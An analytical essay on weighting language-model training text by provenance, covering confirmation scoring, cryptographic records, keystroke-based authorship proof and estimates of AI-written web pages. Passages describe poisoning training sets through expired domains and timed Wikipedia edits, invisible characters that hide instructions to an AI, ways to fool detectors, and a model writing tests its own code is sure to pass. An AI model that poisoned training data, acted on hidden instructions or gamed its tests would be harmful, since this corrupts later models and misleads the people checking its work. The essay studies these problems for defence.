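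The Google model did not look for copying, because nobody knew how to do so for billions of sources. *Scaling up Copy Detection* (2015) reports methods that handle thousands of sources in seconds on one server, but the 5.6 million websites that Google scored form about 16 trillion pairs. Provenance records could help a great deal, because a record that links an article to the agency report behind it makes detection unnecessary. But anyone who wants credit for an independent confirmation will leave the link out, so some detection would still be needed to check the records.

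Truth discovery is also hard to apply to ordinary text. Vydiswaran, Zhai and Roth point out in *Content-driven Trust Propagation Framework* that it assumes structured data or accurate extraction of facts, and free text provides neither. Language models can now do more of this work, and *Single and Multi Truth Data Fusion using Large Language Models* (2026) compares them with older methods on data that include bookstore listings. But a language model that settles disagreements between sources may draw on what it learned in training, and its mistakes could then affect which text is used to train the next model.

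### From a score to influence

Bayes' rule gives a probability, but it doesn't determine how much a model should learn from a text that is 94% likely to be true. The choice of how to convert probability into weight can matter more than the evidence. If the weight equals the probability, three independent confirmations give a text only 5% more weight than two. If the weight equals the odds, they give it four times as much, and if it equals the logarithm of the odds, they give it 50% more.

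The score also covers only confirmations. Human decisions need a separate term, and how a developer combines the two terms determines the ranking that the basic formula leaves open. Multiplying them gives a low weight both to the private diary, which nobody has confirmed, and to the machine-written proof, which involved almost no human decisions. Adding them gives the diary weight for its human decisions and the proof weight for its confirmations.

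Many schemes set a minimum weight so that doubtful text still counts for something. *From Reliable Text to Real Voices* (2026), which trains a speech synthesizer, uses

$$w = \max\left(0.10,\ (1-d)^3\right),$$

where $d$ is a disagreement score between 0 and 1. A disagreement of 0.2 roughly halves an example's weight, and anything above about 0.54 gets the minimum. The paper also notes that AdamW, a widely used training algorithm, need not change its steps in proportion to the weights. AdamW divides each step by a running measure of recent gradient sizes, which largely cancels any change that affects all examples equally.

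Some arithmetic shows what weighting costs. Take 100 texts of equal length, of which 10 have records and a weight of 1, and 90 have no record and a weight of 0.2. The total weight is $10 \times 1 + 90 \times 0.2 = 28$, so the recorded tenth has $10/28 = 35.7\%$ of the influence. The *effective sample size* is the number of equally weighted texts that would give an equally noisy average:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum w\right)^2}{\sum w^2} = \frac{28^2}{10 \times 1^2 + 90 \times 0.2^2} = \frac{784}{13.6} \approx 58.$$

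By this measure, the developer has given up 42 of the 100 texts to increase the influence of 10. Other weights for the unrecorded texts give:

| Weight of each unrecorded text | Recorded texts' share of influence | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 100 |
| 0.5 | 18.2% | 93 |
| 0.2 | 35.7% | 58 |
| 0.05 | 69.0% | 21 |
| 0 | 100% | 10 |

The formula assumes that texts are independent and equally informative, so it gives only a rough estimate of how much information is lost by weighting and can't predict how good the model will be. It does show that moderate weights lose little information and extreme weights lose much more.

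The trade-off is much worse when records are rare. With 10 recorded texts among 10,000, a weight of 0.2 for the rest gives the recorded ones only 0.5% of the influence. Bringing that back up to 35.7% would require giving each recorded text about 555 times the weight of an unrecorded one, and the effective sample size would fall from 10,000 to 78. A model trained that way might memorize the ten texts.

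### Scoring a missing record

With Bayes' rule, a missing record can count as evidence about whether a text is careful. Suppose that 1% of careful texts and 0.1% of careless ones have records. The likelihood ratio for a missing record is then $0.99/0.999$, or about 0.99, so it is almost no reason for suspicion. If 90% of careful texts and 30% of careless ones had records, the ratio would be $0.10/0.70$, or one seventh. The penalty for a missing record should therefore start near zero and grow as records become common, and it should depend on when and where the text was published. A forum post from 2009 couldn't have had a C2PA manifest, so the lack of one is no evidence of carelessness. The post's age should be backed by evidence, such as an old archived copy, because spammers would otherwise backdate their pages.

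A fixed penalty can also discourage honest labelling. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a system that searches health documents and multiplies each document's relevance by a reliability score for its type. Peer-reviewed work gets 0.95, blogs 0.50, user-generated text 0.40, unknown sources 0.35 and AI-generated text 0.30. The paper presents these scores as assumptions and doesn't claim they are optimal. They may work well enough for search, but if training weights followed the same order, a publisher who labelled an article as AI-generated could raise its weight by deleting the label.

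A rule that adding a record never lowers a text's weight would fix this, but it would also prevent honest disclosure of machine authorship or a failed check from lowering the weight. A partial solution is to keep unfavorable checks outside the author's control. If laboratory B had found no lead, it could publish that result itself, and the newspaper couldn't improve its score by removing the manifest.

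### Whether long chains should count for more

The length of a provenance chain is poor evidence that a claim is true. If each step has a 2% chance of garbling the claim and nobody corrects the errors, the probability that the claim is intact after ten steps is $0.98^{10}$, or about 82%. Steps such as format changes and republication add signatures without testing the claim, and they are the easiest to add.

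It makes more sense to credit only steps that could have had the opposite result. An editor who rejects nine submissions out of ten exercises more judgment than one who approves everything, and the likelihood ratio already weights confirmations this way. But a manifest contains only the approval. Estimating how selective an editor is would require a record of rejected articles, which newspapers rarely publish.

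*A Recursive Bayesian Model of Reputation*, an article on a personal website, suggests a more cautious rule. It starts from a trusted set of people and gives each person a probability of being truthful. A claim's probability of being true is then at least the highest probability among its endorsers. Three endorsers at 80% therefore guarantee only 80%, whereas three independent checks of ratio 4 gave 98.5%. Adding a thousand endorsers who are no more truthful doesn't raise this minimum, which makes the rule hard to exploit with fake accounts. However, a real replication by an equally good laboratory doesn't raise it either.

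### When writers optimize for the score

All these ratios describe how people behaved before their behavior affected the weight of their text. Suppose people who make false claims learn which checkers are lenient, and the share of their false claims that is confirmed rises from 20% to 60%. True claims are still confirmed 80% of the time. The ratio falls from 4 to 1.33, and three confirmations now justify only a 70% probability that a claim is true. A scheme that still uses the old ratio will calculate 98.5%.

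An author can raise an article's weight without forging its record, either by padding the article with easily confirmed facts or by asking ten friendly organizations for a check and publishing only the three that pass. Human involvement is just as easy to imitate. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *the cylon problem and informational power* describes how the newspaper company McClatchy wanted to put reporters' names on AI-generated stories. One of its vice presidents said that human bylines would show "authority" on Google and make the stories rank higher. Journalists at several of its papers responded with a byline strike. A provenance score that rewarded human authorship would give publishers a second reason to put reporters' names on AI-generated stories.

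Reputation scores also invite attacks on identity, such as posing as many people or taking over a name that others trust, as *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) notes. The paper's system keeps a separate trust score for each subject, so the trust a source earns on sports results doesn't carry over to its claims about medicine. Developers could also keep auditing random samples of confirmed claims and update the ratios from the results. The audits have to be random and continuous, because authors would prepare for a fixed set of test claims.

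### Roemmele's formula

The technology writer Brian Roemmele proposes a rule that treats authority as a warning sign. Roemmele released it as a few lines of code on 25 November 2025, and the *Complete Training Guide* of an open-source project that implements the rule reproduces them. The code adds an extra term to the ordinary training loss:

$$L_{\text{extra}} = \alpha\left(\ln(1 - a + 10^{-8}) + H\right)^2.$$

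Here $a$ is an authority score from 0 to 0.99, which is higher for more official sources. The "provenance entropy" $H$ measures in bits how widely the evidence for the text is spread, and $\alpha$ is a constant, usually 2.7. The guide gives a 1923 patent an authority of 0.05 and an entropy of 7.5 bits, so its extra term is about 150. A 2024 Wikipedia article has an authority of 0.90 and an entropy of 1 bit, so its term is about 4.6. The guide concludes that the patent contributes about 32 times as much to training.

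As written, the formula can't have that effect. The extra term contains only $a$ and $H$, which come from the record and don't depend on the model's parameters, so its gradient, the slope that training follows, is zero. The term increases the patent's loss but doesn't change the patent's influence on training.

Multiplying each document's ordinary loss by the term would turn the term into a real weight, but squaring would make that weight rise again for the most authoritative sources. At an entropy of 1 bit, the weight falls to about zero at an authority of 0.63, then rises to 4.6 at 0.90 and 35 at 0.99. The most official source would get nearly eight times the weight of the Wikipedia article, which is the opposite of what Roemmele wants. The inputs are also doubtful, because an entropy of 7.5 bits corresponds to evidence spread evenly over about 180 sources, which is hard to imagine for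 a single patent.

The project raises the authority score for citations, institutional names and phrases such as "experts agree", and lowers it for texts from before 1970. RAND's *Data Provenance* lists citation counts and institutional affiliation among the signals that can be used to score a source as trustworthy, so the same facts would raise a text's weight under one method and lower it under the other. Roemmele is right that many official-looking sources may all repeat one original, but copy detection addresses that dependence without assuming that old patents are more reliable than medical guidelines.

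No controlled test of the formula seems to exist. The guide shows a model choosing the primary source in 17 of 20 multiple-choice questions, but it presents this as "expected output" and gives no result for a model trained without the extra term. A fair test would compare two models trained on the same data, one with the term and one without. The guide also has users rebalance their data so that at least a quarter comes from low-authority sources. The extra term has no gradient, so if a model trained this way came to prefer old patents, the likely cause would be the choice of data.

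## Tests of whether a record can be trusted

A weighting formula does not check whether the record is true. Someone can therefore gain more influence over a model by writing a false record, such as one in which laboratory B confirms an article that nobody there has seen. Cryptography makes this lie easy to detect. Other false claims are much harder to detect, and one of the hardest is that a person wrote the text.

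### What the cryptography proves

Suppose the newspaper hashes its corrected article about lead with SHA-256, a standard function that turns any text into 256 bits. Changing one comma changes about half of those bits, and nobody knows a feasible way to make another text with the same hash. A developer whose copy gives the same 256 bits therefore has the same text, down to the last space. This only helps if the developer got the hash from a safe source, because an attacker who can replace both the article and the hash beside it can make the two match.

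A digital signature deals with that problem. The newspaper keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. Its software computes the signature from the article's hash and the private key, and anyone can check the result with the public key. A valid signature proves that somebody with the private key signed this exact text. It shows that the newspaper signed it only if the public key belongs to the newspaper and nobody has stolen the private key. It also doesn't show that anyone read the article, since software can sign ten thousand articles overnight.

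To get a trusted timestamp, the newspaper sends the hash to an outside service, which adds the time and signs the two together. This proves that the text existed no later than that time. The text may be much older. Anyone can get a 2026 timestamp for a diary from 1926, so a 2026 timestamp is no evidence of whether a large language model wrote the text. A 2009 timestamp on a forum post is excellent evidence that no large language model wrote it, because none existed then.

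A newspaper could still delete or replace its own old records, but a public append-only log makes this visible. The log's software hashes every entry, then hashes the hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash, the *root*, covers everything. Proving that an article is among a billion entries takes about 30 hashes, because $2^{30}$ is about a billion. A similar proof shows that today's log still contains all of yesterday's entries. The operator could show one log to the newspaper and another to the developer, so outsiders have to compare the roots they receive.

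Logs would help with two problems that signed manifests don't solve. An article's original manifest can't point to a later correction, but a developer could search the newspaper's log for one. And if a laboratory logs each test before running it and then withholds an unfavorable result, the log will show a test with no result.

None of these checks tests whether a text is true, so the uncorrected article of 6 March could pass them all.

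### Pages that change between selection and download

Hashes are especially useful when one person selects a page and someone else downloads it later. Many image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and whoever trains a model has to download the images. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues pointed out in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) that some of the domain names on these lists had expired, so anyone could buy them and serve different images. They calculated that in 2022 an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the roughly 400 million images in LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, for $60.

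An accurate record of the original page would not help here, because the page has since changed. If the list included a hash of each image, the downloader could detect the swap, but it would also reject harmless changes, such as resized images. Hashing a whole web page causes the same problem when its advertisements change, so it makes more sense to hash only the article's text.

Carlini and colleagues also described an attack that hashes don't stop. Wikipedia publishes snapshots of its articles on a predictable schedule, and many developers train on them. An attacker can insert a falsehood into an article shortly before it is copied into the snapshot. Volunteers may remove the falsehood from the article within the hour, but it stays in the snapshot. The researchers estimated that an attacker could alter 6.5% of Wikipedia's articles this way if nobody took other measures. A hash of the snapshot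 can't reveal the falsehood, because the falsehood was already there when the hash was computed. Waiting to see which edits survive would help, as would copying the articles in an order that attackers can't predict.

### Why text is the hard case

An image file can store a provenance record alongside the picture, but a plain text file contains only characters, so its record has to be inserted among them or stored separately.

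Text also changes in ways readers can't see. A computer can store "é" as one character or as an "e" followed by an accent, and the two versions have different hashes. Condrey (2026), in *A Conformant Mechanism for Content Binding in Text Streams*, notes that macOS and some databases convert between these forms automatically, and that systems disagree about which characters end a line. Developers change the text much more when they prepare it for training, by stripping menus, removing duplicates and cutting documents into pieces. After that, the text won't match the publisher's hash. A developer therefore has to check the record when the text arrives, before any cleaning, and keep a log of each later step.

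C2PA writes the manifest in invisible characters. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes 256 *variation selectors*. A selector normally follows a visible character and picks a version of it, such as a colored or a plain heart. A byte also has 256 possible values, so C2PA assigns one selector to each value and writes the manifest byte by byte. If someone copies the whole article into an email, the manifest goes with it. If they copy one paragraph, they may leave the manifest behind, or copy it with text that no longer matches the manifest's hash.

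The method takes a lot of space. In UTF-8, the usual way to store text, 16 of the selectors take three bytes each and the other 240 take four. A 10,000-byte manifest therefore grows to about 39,000 bytes, many times the size of a short news article.

Constable and Hadley (2026), in *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, brought the scheme to the attention of the Unicode Technical Committee. They wrote that the characters are valid but that C2PA uses them in a way the standard doesn't allow, because a selector belongs in a sequence of exactly two characters, the visible one and the selector. They conceded that C2PA's design mostly avoids the committee's usual complaint about invisible control characters, which is that they break search and the shaping of letters. They also asked whether Unicode's own rules were clear enough. They suspected that the European Union's AI Act had made the matter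 urgent, since it requires machine-readable marks on AI-generated text, and regulators might expect those marks even in a plain text file.

The committee discussed the scheme on 21 January 2026. According to the Unicode Consortium's *Approved Minutes of UTC Meeting 186* (2026), members raised problems of fragility, security and conformance. They recommended a formal liaison with C2PA and assigned people to clarify which uses of variation selectors break the rules. In March, Freytag, Davis and Scherer proposed new definitions for Unicode 18.0 in *Make sequences with multiple variation selectors in a row formally non-conformant* (2026). Under their proposal, software should display every misplaced selector as a missing character, which usually looks like an empty box. They propose this because attackers can use invisible characters to hide instructions to an AI system from human readers. If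 software makers follow the proposal, a 10,000-byte manifest will appear as about 10,000 boxes at the end of the article.

Developers have the same reason to strip invisible characters from training text. If they do so before reading the manifests, they will delete the records along with the attacks.

One alternative is to make the record visible. Condrey proposes putting the manifest in a block that begins and ends with fixed lines of ordinary characters, a format similar to the one encrypted email has used for decades. The manifest is written in Base64, which turns every three bytes into four ordinary characters, so 10,000 bytes become about 13,500. The block survives copying and storage, but readers will find it ugly and may delete it. In the draft, a signature covers only the text before the first block, so it stays valid if anyone adds a paragraph after the block, and a careless verifier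 could accept the addition. A developer would have to discard that paragraph, or at least treat it as unrecorded.

The other option is to keep the record in an external registry. If the registry finds records by hash, changing a single space in the text makes the lookup fail. The registry could instead match texts by similarity, as developers already do to find near-duplicates. A common method splits each text into overlapping runs of, say, five words, then divides the number of runs the two texts share by the total number of distinct runs across both.

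This tolerance is a problem when a small edit changes the meaning. Suppose the reporter's draft has 300 words, and so 296 runs of five, all different. Shortening "one of the school's six taps" to "the school's taps" removes nine runs and creates six new ones. The similarity is

$$\frac{296-9}{296+6} = \frac{287}{302} \approx 95\%.$$

Developers often treat texts that are more than about 80% similar as duplicates, so the registry would attach the draft's record to the version with the error. A sensible system would use the approximate match only to find the record, then compare the two texts word by word and give no credit to the passages that differ. It would also need timestamps, because someone could copy an unregistered article and register it first.

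### Whether a person wrote it

Even a record that belongs to exactly this text may be wrong about who wrote it. Software can be used to assess whether a model wrote the finished text without any record, but this approach has its own problems. The alternative is to collect evidence while the text is being written.

*Proof of Process* (Condrey, 2026) proposes a standard format for such evidence. Condrey works at WritersLogic, which develops software for this purpose. He submitted the proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. While someone writes, a program on their computer saves a series of checkpoints. Each contains a hash of the document so far, counts of the characters added and deleted, the previous checkpoint's hash and data about the rhythm of the typing, but not the text itself. Because each checkpoint contains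 the previous one's hash, anyone who alters an early checkpoint has to recompute all the later ones.

Recomputing hashes takes almost no time, so the draft adds a delay. Between checkpoints the program computes a *verifiable delay function*, a calculation that extra processors can't speed up because each step needs the result of the step before. A simple version hashes a value, hashes the result, and continues for $n$ steps. At $s$ steps per second this takes $n/s$ seconds, so faking a three-hour record takes about three hours on a similar machine.

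However, nobody has to be present for those three hours. A server with 64 processor cores could fake 64 records at once, so the delay is a weak defense against spammers. The typing rhythm is meant to show that a person was present, but the evidence for it comes from the author's own computer. The draft acknowledges this by separating claims that anyone can check from the record, such as the minimum time that passed, from claims that require trust in the computer, such as where the keystrokes came from. It claims only that forgery takes more resources, not that it is impossible, and it leaves whoever reads the evidence to judge whether a human wrote the text.

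A companion draft, *Proof of Process (PoP)* (Condrey, 2026), covers how a verifier should judge the evidence and estimate how hard it would be to forge. It also describes *tool receipts*, which attribute contributions to AI tools. Condrey's slides, also titled *Proof of Process (PoP)*, present these as statements signed by the tools. The receipts depend on a cooperative tool and an honest author, since an author who retypes a chatbot's answer from a phone has no receipt to include.

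#### The zero-knowledge version

Typing data can reveal who is typing, whether the person is stressed and possibly early signs of Parkinson's disease. *Privacy-Preserving Proof of Human Authorship via Zero-Knowledge Process Attestation* (Condrey, 2026) therefore uses *zero-knowledge proofs*, which allow someone to prove that hidden data meet certain conditions without revealing the data. The proof shows that the delay calculations are correct, that the typing measurements fall within the normal human range, and that the document grew in a way consistent with human editing. The author's computer produces the proof, and the verifier learns only whether each checkpoint passes. For an hour of writing, producing the proof took 23.4 seconds on an Apple M3 computer. The proof is 256 bytes long, and checking it takes about 8 milliseconds.

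Condrey estimates that a forged checkpoint has a 5.8% chance of passing. An hour of writing has 120 checkpoints, so Condrey calculates the chance that all of them pass as $0.058^{120}$, or less than $10^{-148}$. This multiplication assumes that forged checkpoints pass or fail independently, which isn't true of a good forgery. A student who retypes a chatbot's essay, for example, passes all 120 checkpoints because the typing is human. Condrey adjusts the figure to $10^{-118}$ because an honest writer's typing is similar from one checkpoint to the next, but this doesn't account for forgeries whose checkpoints all pass for the same reason.

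Mathematically, a successful proof guarantees only that the prover has numbers that meet the conditions. It can't guarantee that the numbers came from a keyboard, or that the person at the keyboard was composing, although the paper describes it as certifying that some human composed the text.

#### The keystroke study

The best evidence against relying on typing rhythm also comes from Condrey. In January 2026, Condrey (2026), in *On the Insecurity of Keystroke-Based AI Authorship Detection*, examined systems that use only the timing of keystrokes. Their main measure is

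$$\delta = \frac{\sigma}{\mu},$$

where $\mu$ is the average gap between keystrokes and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the gaps. People type unevenly, so $\delta$ averaged 0.987 in 13,000 human sessions. It averaged 0.151 in simulated automatic typing, and a threshold of 0.269 separated the two groups perfectly.

The simplest attack is to type out model-written text by hand. All 34 recorded sessions in which people copied out essays by language models passed the threshold. When Condrey added two other collections, all 879 copying sessions passed. Typing a 500-word essay at 50 words per minute takes ten minutes and requires no technical skill.

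The other attacks use software to produce human-looking gaps. Condrey generated 2,000 forged sessions by three methods, and each of five classifiers, using seven timing measurements, accepted at least 99.8% of them as human. The defense could be stronger, because these classifiers were trained to distinguish people from crude automation, without any forgeries in the training data. In human typing, long gaps are slightly more likely to follow long gaps, and two of the forging methods don't reproduce this. A classifier trained on forgeries could use this difference, although Condrey notes that forgers could then correct it. Raising the threshold is a poor solution because, at 0.90, the system rejects 32.6% of real people and still accepts 44% of the forgeries from the best method, a small neural network.

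For copying by hand, Condrey offers a theorem:

$$I\big(f(\tau);\ \text{Provenance} \mid s, M_u\big) = 0.$$

Here $\tau$ is the timing data, $f$ is anything that software computes from them, $s$ is the sequence of characters, and $M_u$ describes how this person types. "Provenance" means only whether the person composed the text or copied it. $I$ is the mutual information, the amount that one thing reveals about another. A value of zero means that no classifier can do better than guess. The theorem needs three assumptions:

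1. The detector sees only keystroke timing.
2. For a given text and typist, the timing has the same distribution whether the person is composing or copying.
3. The copier types the same characters as someone composing the text would.

The conclusion that timing can't distinguish composing from copying rests almost entirely on the second assumption, that both produce the same timing. Condrey calls this assumption idealized and reports that it is false in practice, because people pause to think when they compose. The practical question is therefore how reliably those pauses distinguish composing from copying.

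That is where the error floor comes from. An earlier experiment with fixed phrases found that composing and copying differed by $d = 1.28$, meaning that the averages were 1.28 standard deviations apart. If both groups follow bell curves of equal width and are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

$$P_e = \Phi\left(-\frac{d}{2}\right) = \Phi(-0.64) \approx 26\%,$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. In the sessions with freely written essays, $d$ was only 0.14, and the formula gives 47%, which is close to guessing.

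Condrey describes the error as at least 26%, but that minimum applies to one measurement under those assumptions, not to every possible use of timing. Such figures are also loose. In the study's own data, a simple classifier made 28 errors on 71 free-text sessions, or 39%, which is lower than the supposed minimum of 47%. With so few sessions, that may be luck.

For weighting, a test's likelihood ratio is more useful than its verdict. A test that is wrong 26% of the time in both directions has a ratio of $74/26$, or about 2.8, so passing it is weaker evidence than a confirmation from the 80/20 checker. If the error rate is 47%, the ratio is about 1.1, and passing is almost no evidence. A system that only looks for automatic typing has a ratio of 1 for distinguishing composers from copiers, because both pass.

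Condrey concludes that keystroke timing shows that a human was present but not that the human was the author: "this technology detects bots, not ghostwriters." This seems right, and anyone can confirm it without the theorem by retyping a page. Checking for presence still helps somewhat against mass production, because retyping 750 million words, or roughly a billion tokens, would take 250,000 hours at 3,000 words an hour. But spammers can avoid that work with software that forges the keystrokes. Secure hardware could make such forgery harder, though it wouldn't stop people from retyping existing text.

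#### One developer, and no adopted standard

Condrey alone wrote the Proof of Process drafts, the zero-knowledge paper, the keystroke study and the proposal for visible blocks. In the keystroke study, Condrey argues that timing alone is inadequate and recommends, among other things, cryptographic links between intermediate drafts and the final text, which Condrey's own format provides. The attacks are easy to repeat, so this overlap doesn't make them less convincing, but it is a reason to want independent tests of the proposed remedy.

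Condrey (2026) argues in *Detecting Cognitive Signatures in Typing Behavior for Non-Intrusive Authorship Verification* that timing becomes informative again when software compares it with the text. People tend to pause before difficult words when composing, but type them at nearly their usual speed when copying. The reported correlation between word difficulty and pause length is 0.35 to 0.55 for composing and less than 0.15 for copying. However, the two ranges come largely from different datasets, so differences between the people or the tasks could explain part of the gap.

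The same paper tested a classifier on essays by 4,971 writers. Given one genuine and one fake session, it would rank them correctly 83% of the time. The fakes were pasted text and three kinds of forged timing. None involved a person copying out an essay, the attack that matters most. A determined copier could also imitate composing by pausing before long words, or by typing a few bad sentences and deleting them.

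The IETF has not endorsed any of this. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft, and a draft expires after six months unless someone updates it. The IETF's page for the main protocol, *Proof of Process (PoP)* (Condrey, 2026), lists it as an individual submission that last changed on 18 February 2026 and has since expired. It belongs to none of the IETF's publication streams. In the slides for a session that the IETF (2026) scheduled for 16 March, Condrey asked for the work to go to the group responsible for remote attestation, the process by which one computer proves its state to another. Later that month, Condrey renamed the protocol in *Cryptographic Proof of Process (CPoP)* (Condrey, 2026), a copy hosted by LF Decentralized Trust Labs. That version is still marked as an individual submission.

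### Confirmations that anyone can repeat

External confirmations can be false too. Someone might invent laboratory B's retest of the kitchen tap, but checking the signature would expose this as long as developers know the laboratory's real public key. The signature would be genuine, however, if the newspaper paid the laboratory for a favorable result, or if an employee had a language model write the report without testing any water.

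Peer review has had all of these problems. Richard Van Noorden reported in *Nature* in December 2023 that the publisher Hindawi had retracted more than 8,000 articles that year, partly because of manipulated peer review. Weixin Liang and colleagues estimated in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (2024) that language models had written or substantially changed between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text in peer reviews at several AI conferences. A well-written review is therefore no longer good evidence that anyone read the paper. This doesn't show that the reviews were worthless, since a reviewer may have read the paper carefully and used a model only to write up the comments.

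The safest confirmations are those that a developer can repeat without trusting the original checker:

| Confirmation | What repeating it takes | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Computer-checked proof | The proof file and a proof-checking program | Whether the formal statement matches the sentence in the article |
| Software tests | The code, the tests and the right software versions | Whether the tests cover the important cases |
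| Statistics from public data | The data and the analysis code | Whether the data are genuine |
| Laboratory retest | A laboratory and access to the tap | What the water contained on an earlier day |
| Peer review | Another expert's time | Whether the first reviewer read the paper |
| Interview with an unnamed source | The reporter's cooperation | Whether the source was right |

Anyone with a computer can repeat the first three checks if the files are public, so it does not matter who ran them originally or whether a machine wrote the text. A correct proof-checking program rejects invalid proofs, but someone can still prove something trivial and describe it as important. Software tests are easier to abuse, because a model that writes both a program and its tests can write tests the program is sure to pass. The record should therefore state both the result and who wrote the tests.

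A developer doesn't need to repeat every check. If 5% of a publisher's claimed passes are false, rechecking 100 chosen at random will catch at least one false claim with probability $1 - 0.95^{100}$, or 99.4%. If a false claim could reduce the training weight of all a publisher's texts, the publisher would have a good reason to be honest.

Once the school replaces the pipe, nobody can repeat the retest of the kitchen tap, so developers have to decide how much they trust laboratory B.

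## How much text has a known origin, and whose text it is

Nearly all existing text has no provenance record, so a developer who cares about its origin needs other evidence. For web pages, it helps to know how many contain text from a language model. The most detailed estimate so far, from Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, is that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that a language model had generated or edited.

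### Counting machine-written pages

The pages come from Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive of the web that supplies much of the text used to train language models. The team used 71 snapshots, the earliest from January 2019. For each snapshot, they sorted websites into six tiers by PageRank, sampled up to 20,000 sites across the tiers, and picked pages at random from each site. This gave them 5.1 million pages with at least 500 characters of main text, or about 80 English words. A simple random sample would have included very few of the most heavily linked sites, so the team took more of those and adjusted the totals afterwards.

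They tested five AI detectors and used two. Open Pangram, a language model trained on labelled examples of human and machine writing, scored every page. Binoculars, which measures how predictable a text is to a pair of language models, scored only the pages with some English.

The team set Open Pangram to flag 1% of the human texts in its test collections. But it flagged 4.5% of real English web pages from before 2022, when there was hardly any machine-written text online, and 28.5% of pages that mix English with another language. Nearly all of these flags must be false alarms, because a commercial detector from the same company flagged only 2 of 20,100 pages from that period. Open Pangram also caught only 72% of the machine-written texts in a large English test collection, and 36% of those in other languages.

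If the error rates are known, correcting for them is simple. Let $p$ be the true share of machine-written pages, $s$ the share of those that the detector catches, and $q$ the share of human pages that it wrongly flags. The share of all pages that it flags is then

$$f = p\,s + (1-p)\,q, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \frac{f-q}{s-q}.$$

With $s = 0.72$ and $q = 0.045$, a detector that flags 27% of pages implies a true share of 33%. Visokay and colleagues use a more elaborate version that estimates the error rates and the true share together and lets them vary by type of page.

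The estimate rises from 11.6% in the most heavily linked tier, which includes Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, to 27.5% in the least linked. The two lowest tiers contain 99% of all sites, including those of a Swedish rabbit breeder and a Louisville dog-walking service. The share is 32.8% for pages only in English and 17.0% for pages with no English. It is 29.5% for addresses ending in .com, but about 6% for those ending in .edu or .gov. The overall share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

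The team gives a 95% interval of 22.9% to 24.4%, which understates the uncertainty. After 2022, a rise in flags could mean more machine-written text or more false alarms, and no one can tell which from the web pages alone. The main model assumes that the detectors' accuracy changed once, after 2021. Assuming that it never changed gives 27.7% but fits the data much worse. In a small pilot that let accuracy change gradually, the final figure fell to between 9% and 22%. The second detector, Binoculars, provides limited help because the model estimated that it was barely better than chance on real web pages. The figure for non-English pages is especially uncertain, since more than half of them are in languages for which the team had no test data.

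### Why other estimates differ

In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) used the Internet Archive to estimate that about 35% of the web was written with AI in mid-2025. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center essay by Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), reports a much lower figure of 10% of English pages in July 2026.

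| Study | Pages counted | Detector | Corrected for errors | Share with AI text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All ages and languages | Open Pangram, Binoculars | Yes | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | All ages, English only | Open Pangram, Binoculars | Yes | 33% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | All ages, English | Open Pangram | No | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English, dated after ChatGPT's release | Open Pangram | No | 35% |
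| Dolezal and colleagues | Newly archived, English | Pangram v3 | No | 35% |

Much of the difference comes from the age of the pages. Dolezal and colleagues took the earliest archived copy of each page, so they measured what people were publishing at the time. A Common Crawl snapshot also contains pages that have been online for twenty years. When Pew looked only at pages dated after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, its figure rose to 35%, matching Dolezal's. The match is limited evidence because, according to Pew's methodology, only 10% to 15% of pages have a machine-readable date, and those aren't a random selection. The two figures also describe periods about a year apart, during which the true share was probably rising.

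Both teams used Open Pangram and counted English pages of all ages from the same archive, so page age can't explain the gap between 33% and 10%. Part of the gap arises because Visokay's team left out pages with little text and stripped the menus from the rest, whereas Pew did neither. Visokay and colleagues calculate that without these steps, the same detector would flag 13% to 19% of English pages. They write that this range "brackets" Pew's 10%, but the whole range is above 10%, so something else must contribute. A different cutoff score may be one cause. Pew's version of the detector flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, compared with 4.5% in the other study, so it seems to have been stricter. Pew also didn't correct for detector errors, but this probably matters less. If its version also catches 72% of machine-written text, the formula raises 10% only to about 13%.

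*DeGenTWeb* (2026) instead counts whole websites on which machine-written text dominates. None of these studies measures the share of words, the figure a developer needs. Long pages are about twice as likely as short ones to contain AI text, but a person may have written most of the words on a page that contains some.

### What a flag is worth

A developer could run a detector on every text that has no record and give the flagged ones less weight. Whether that makes sense depends on how common machine-written text is in the collection. Suppose a detector catches 90% of machine-written pages and correctly passes 98% of human ones. These are invented rates, and better than those of Open Pangram. In 10,000 pages it gives:

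| | 24% machine-written | 1% machine-written |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-written pages flagged | 2,160 of 2,400 | 90 of 100 |
| Human pages flagged | 152 of 7,600 | 198 of 9,900 |
| Chance that a flag is right | 93% | 31% |

The detector has the same error rates in both columns, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of $0.90/0.02 = 45$ in each, but the prior odds are more than thirty times lower in the second. The 1% case is realistic because it is roughly Pew's figure for government and university pages, and anything archived before 2020 should be well below it.

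A developer should therefore check a text's date before running a detector on it. If a trustworthy archive has a copy from 2009, any flag on that text is a false alarm, so the detector can only do harm. For newer text, the detector's result should change the weight by an amount that depends on the collection. If the developer wants human text to have a weight of 1 and machine-written text a weight of 0.2, a flagged page should get an average weight of about 0.25 in the first collection and 0.75 in the second, so a fixed penalty for all flagged pages would be wrong in at least one of them.

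Real error rates also differ between groups of writers. At Open Pangram's measured rates, a flag is right about 89% of the time on an English page but only about 39% of the time on a page that mixes English with another language, assuming the detector catches the same share of machine text on both. False alarms also cluster within sites, which Visokay and colleagues think may be because site templates trigger them. This clustering means that false alarms could remove most of one community's forum instead of being spread thinly over the web.

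A second detector helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. The two detectors from Pangram tend to miss the same texts, so their agreement adds little evidence. Anyone who wants a higher weight can rewrite a text until the detectors no longer flag it.

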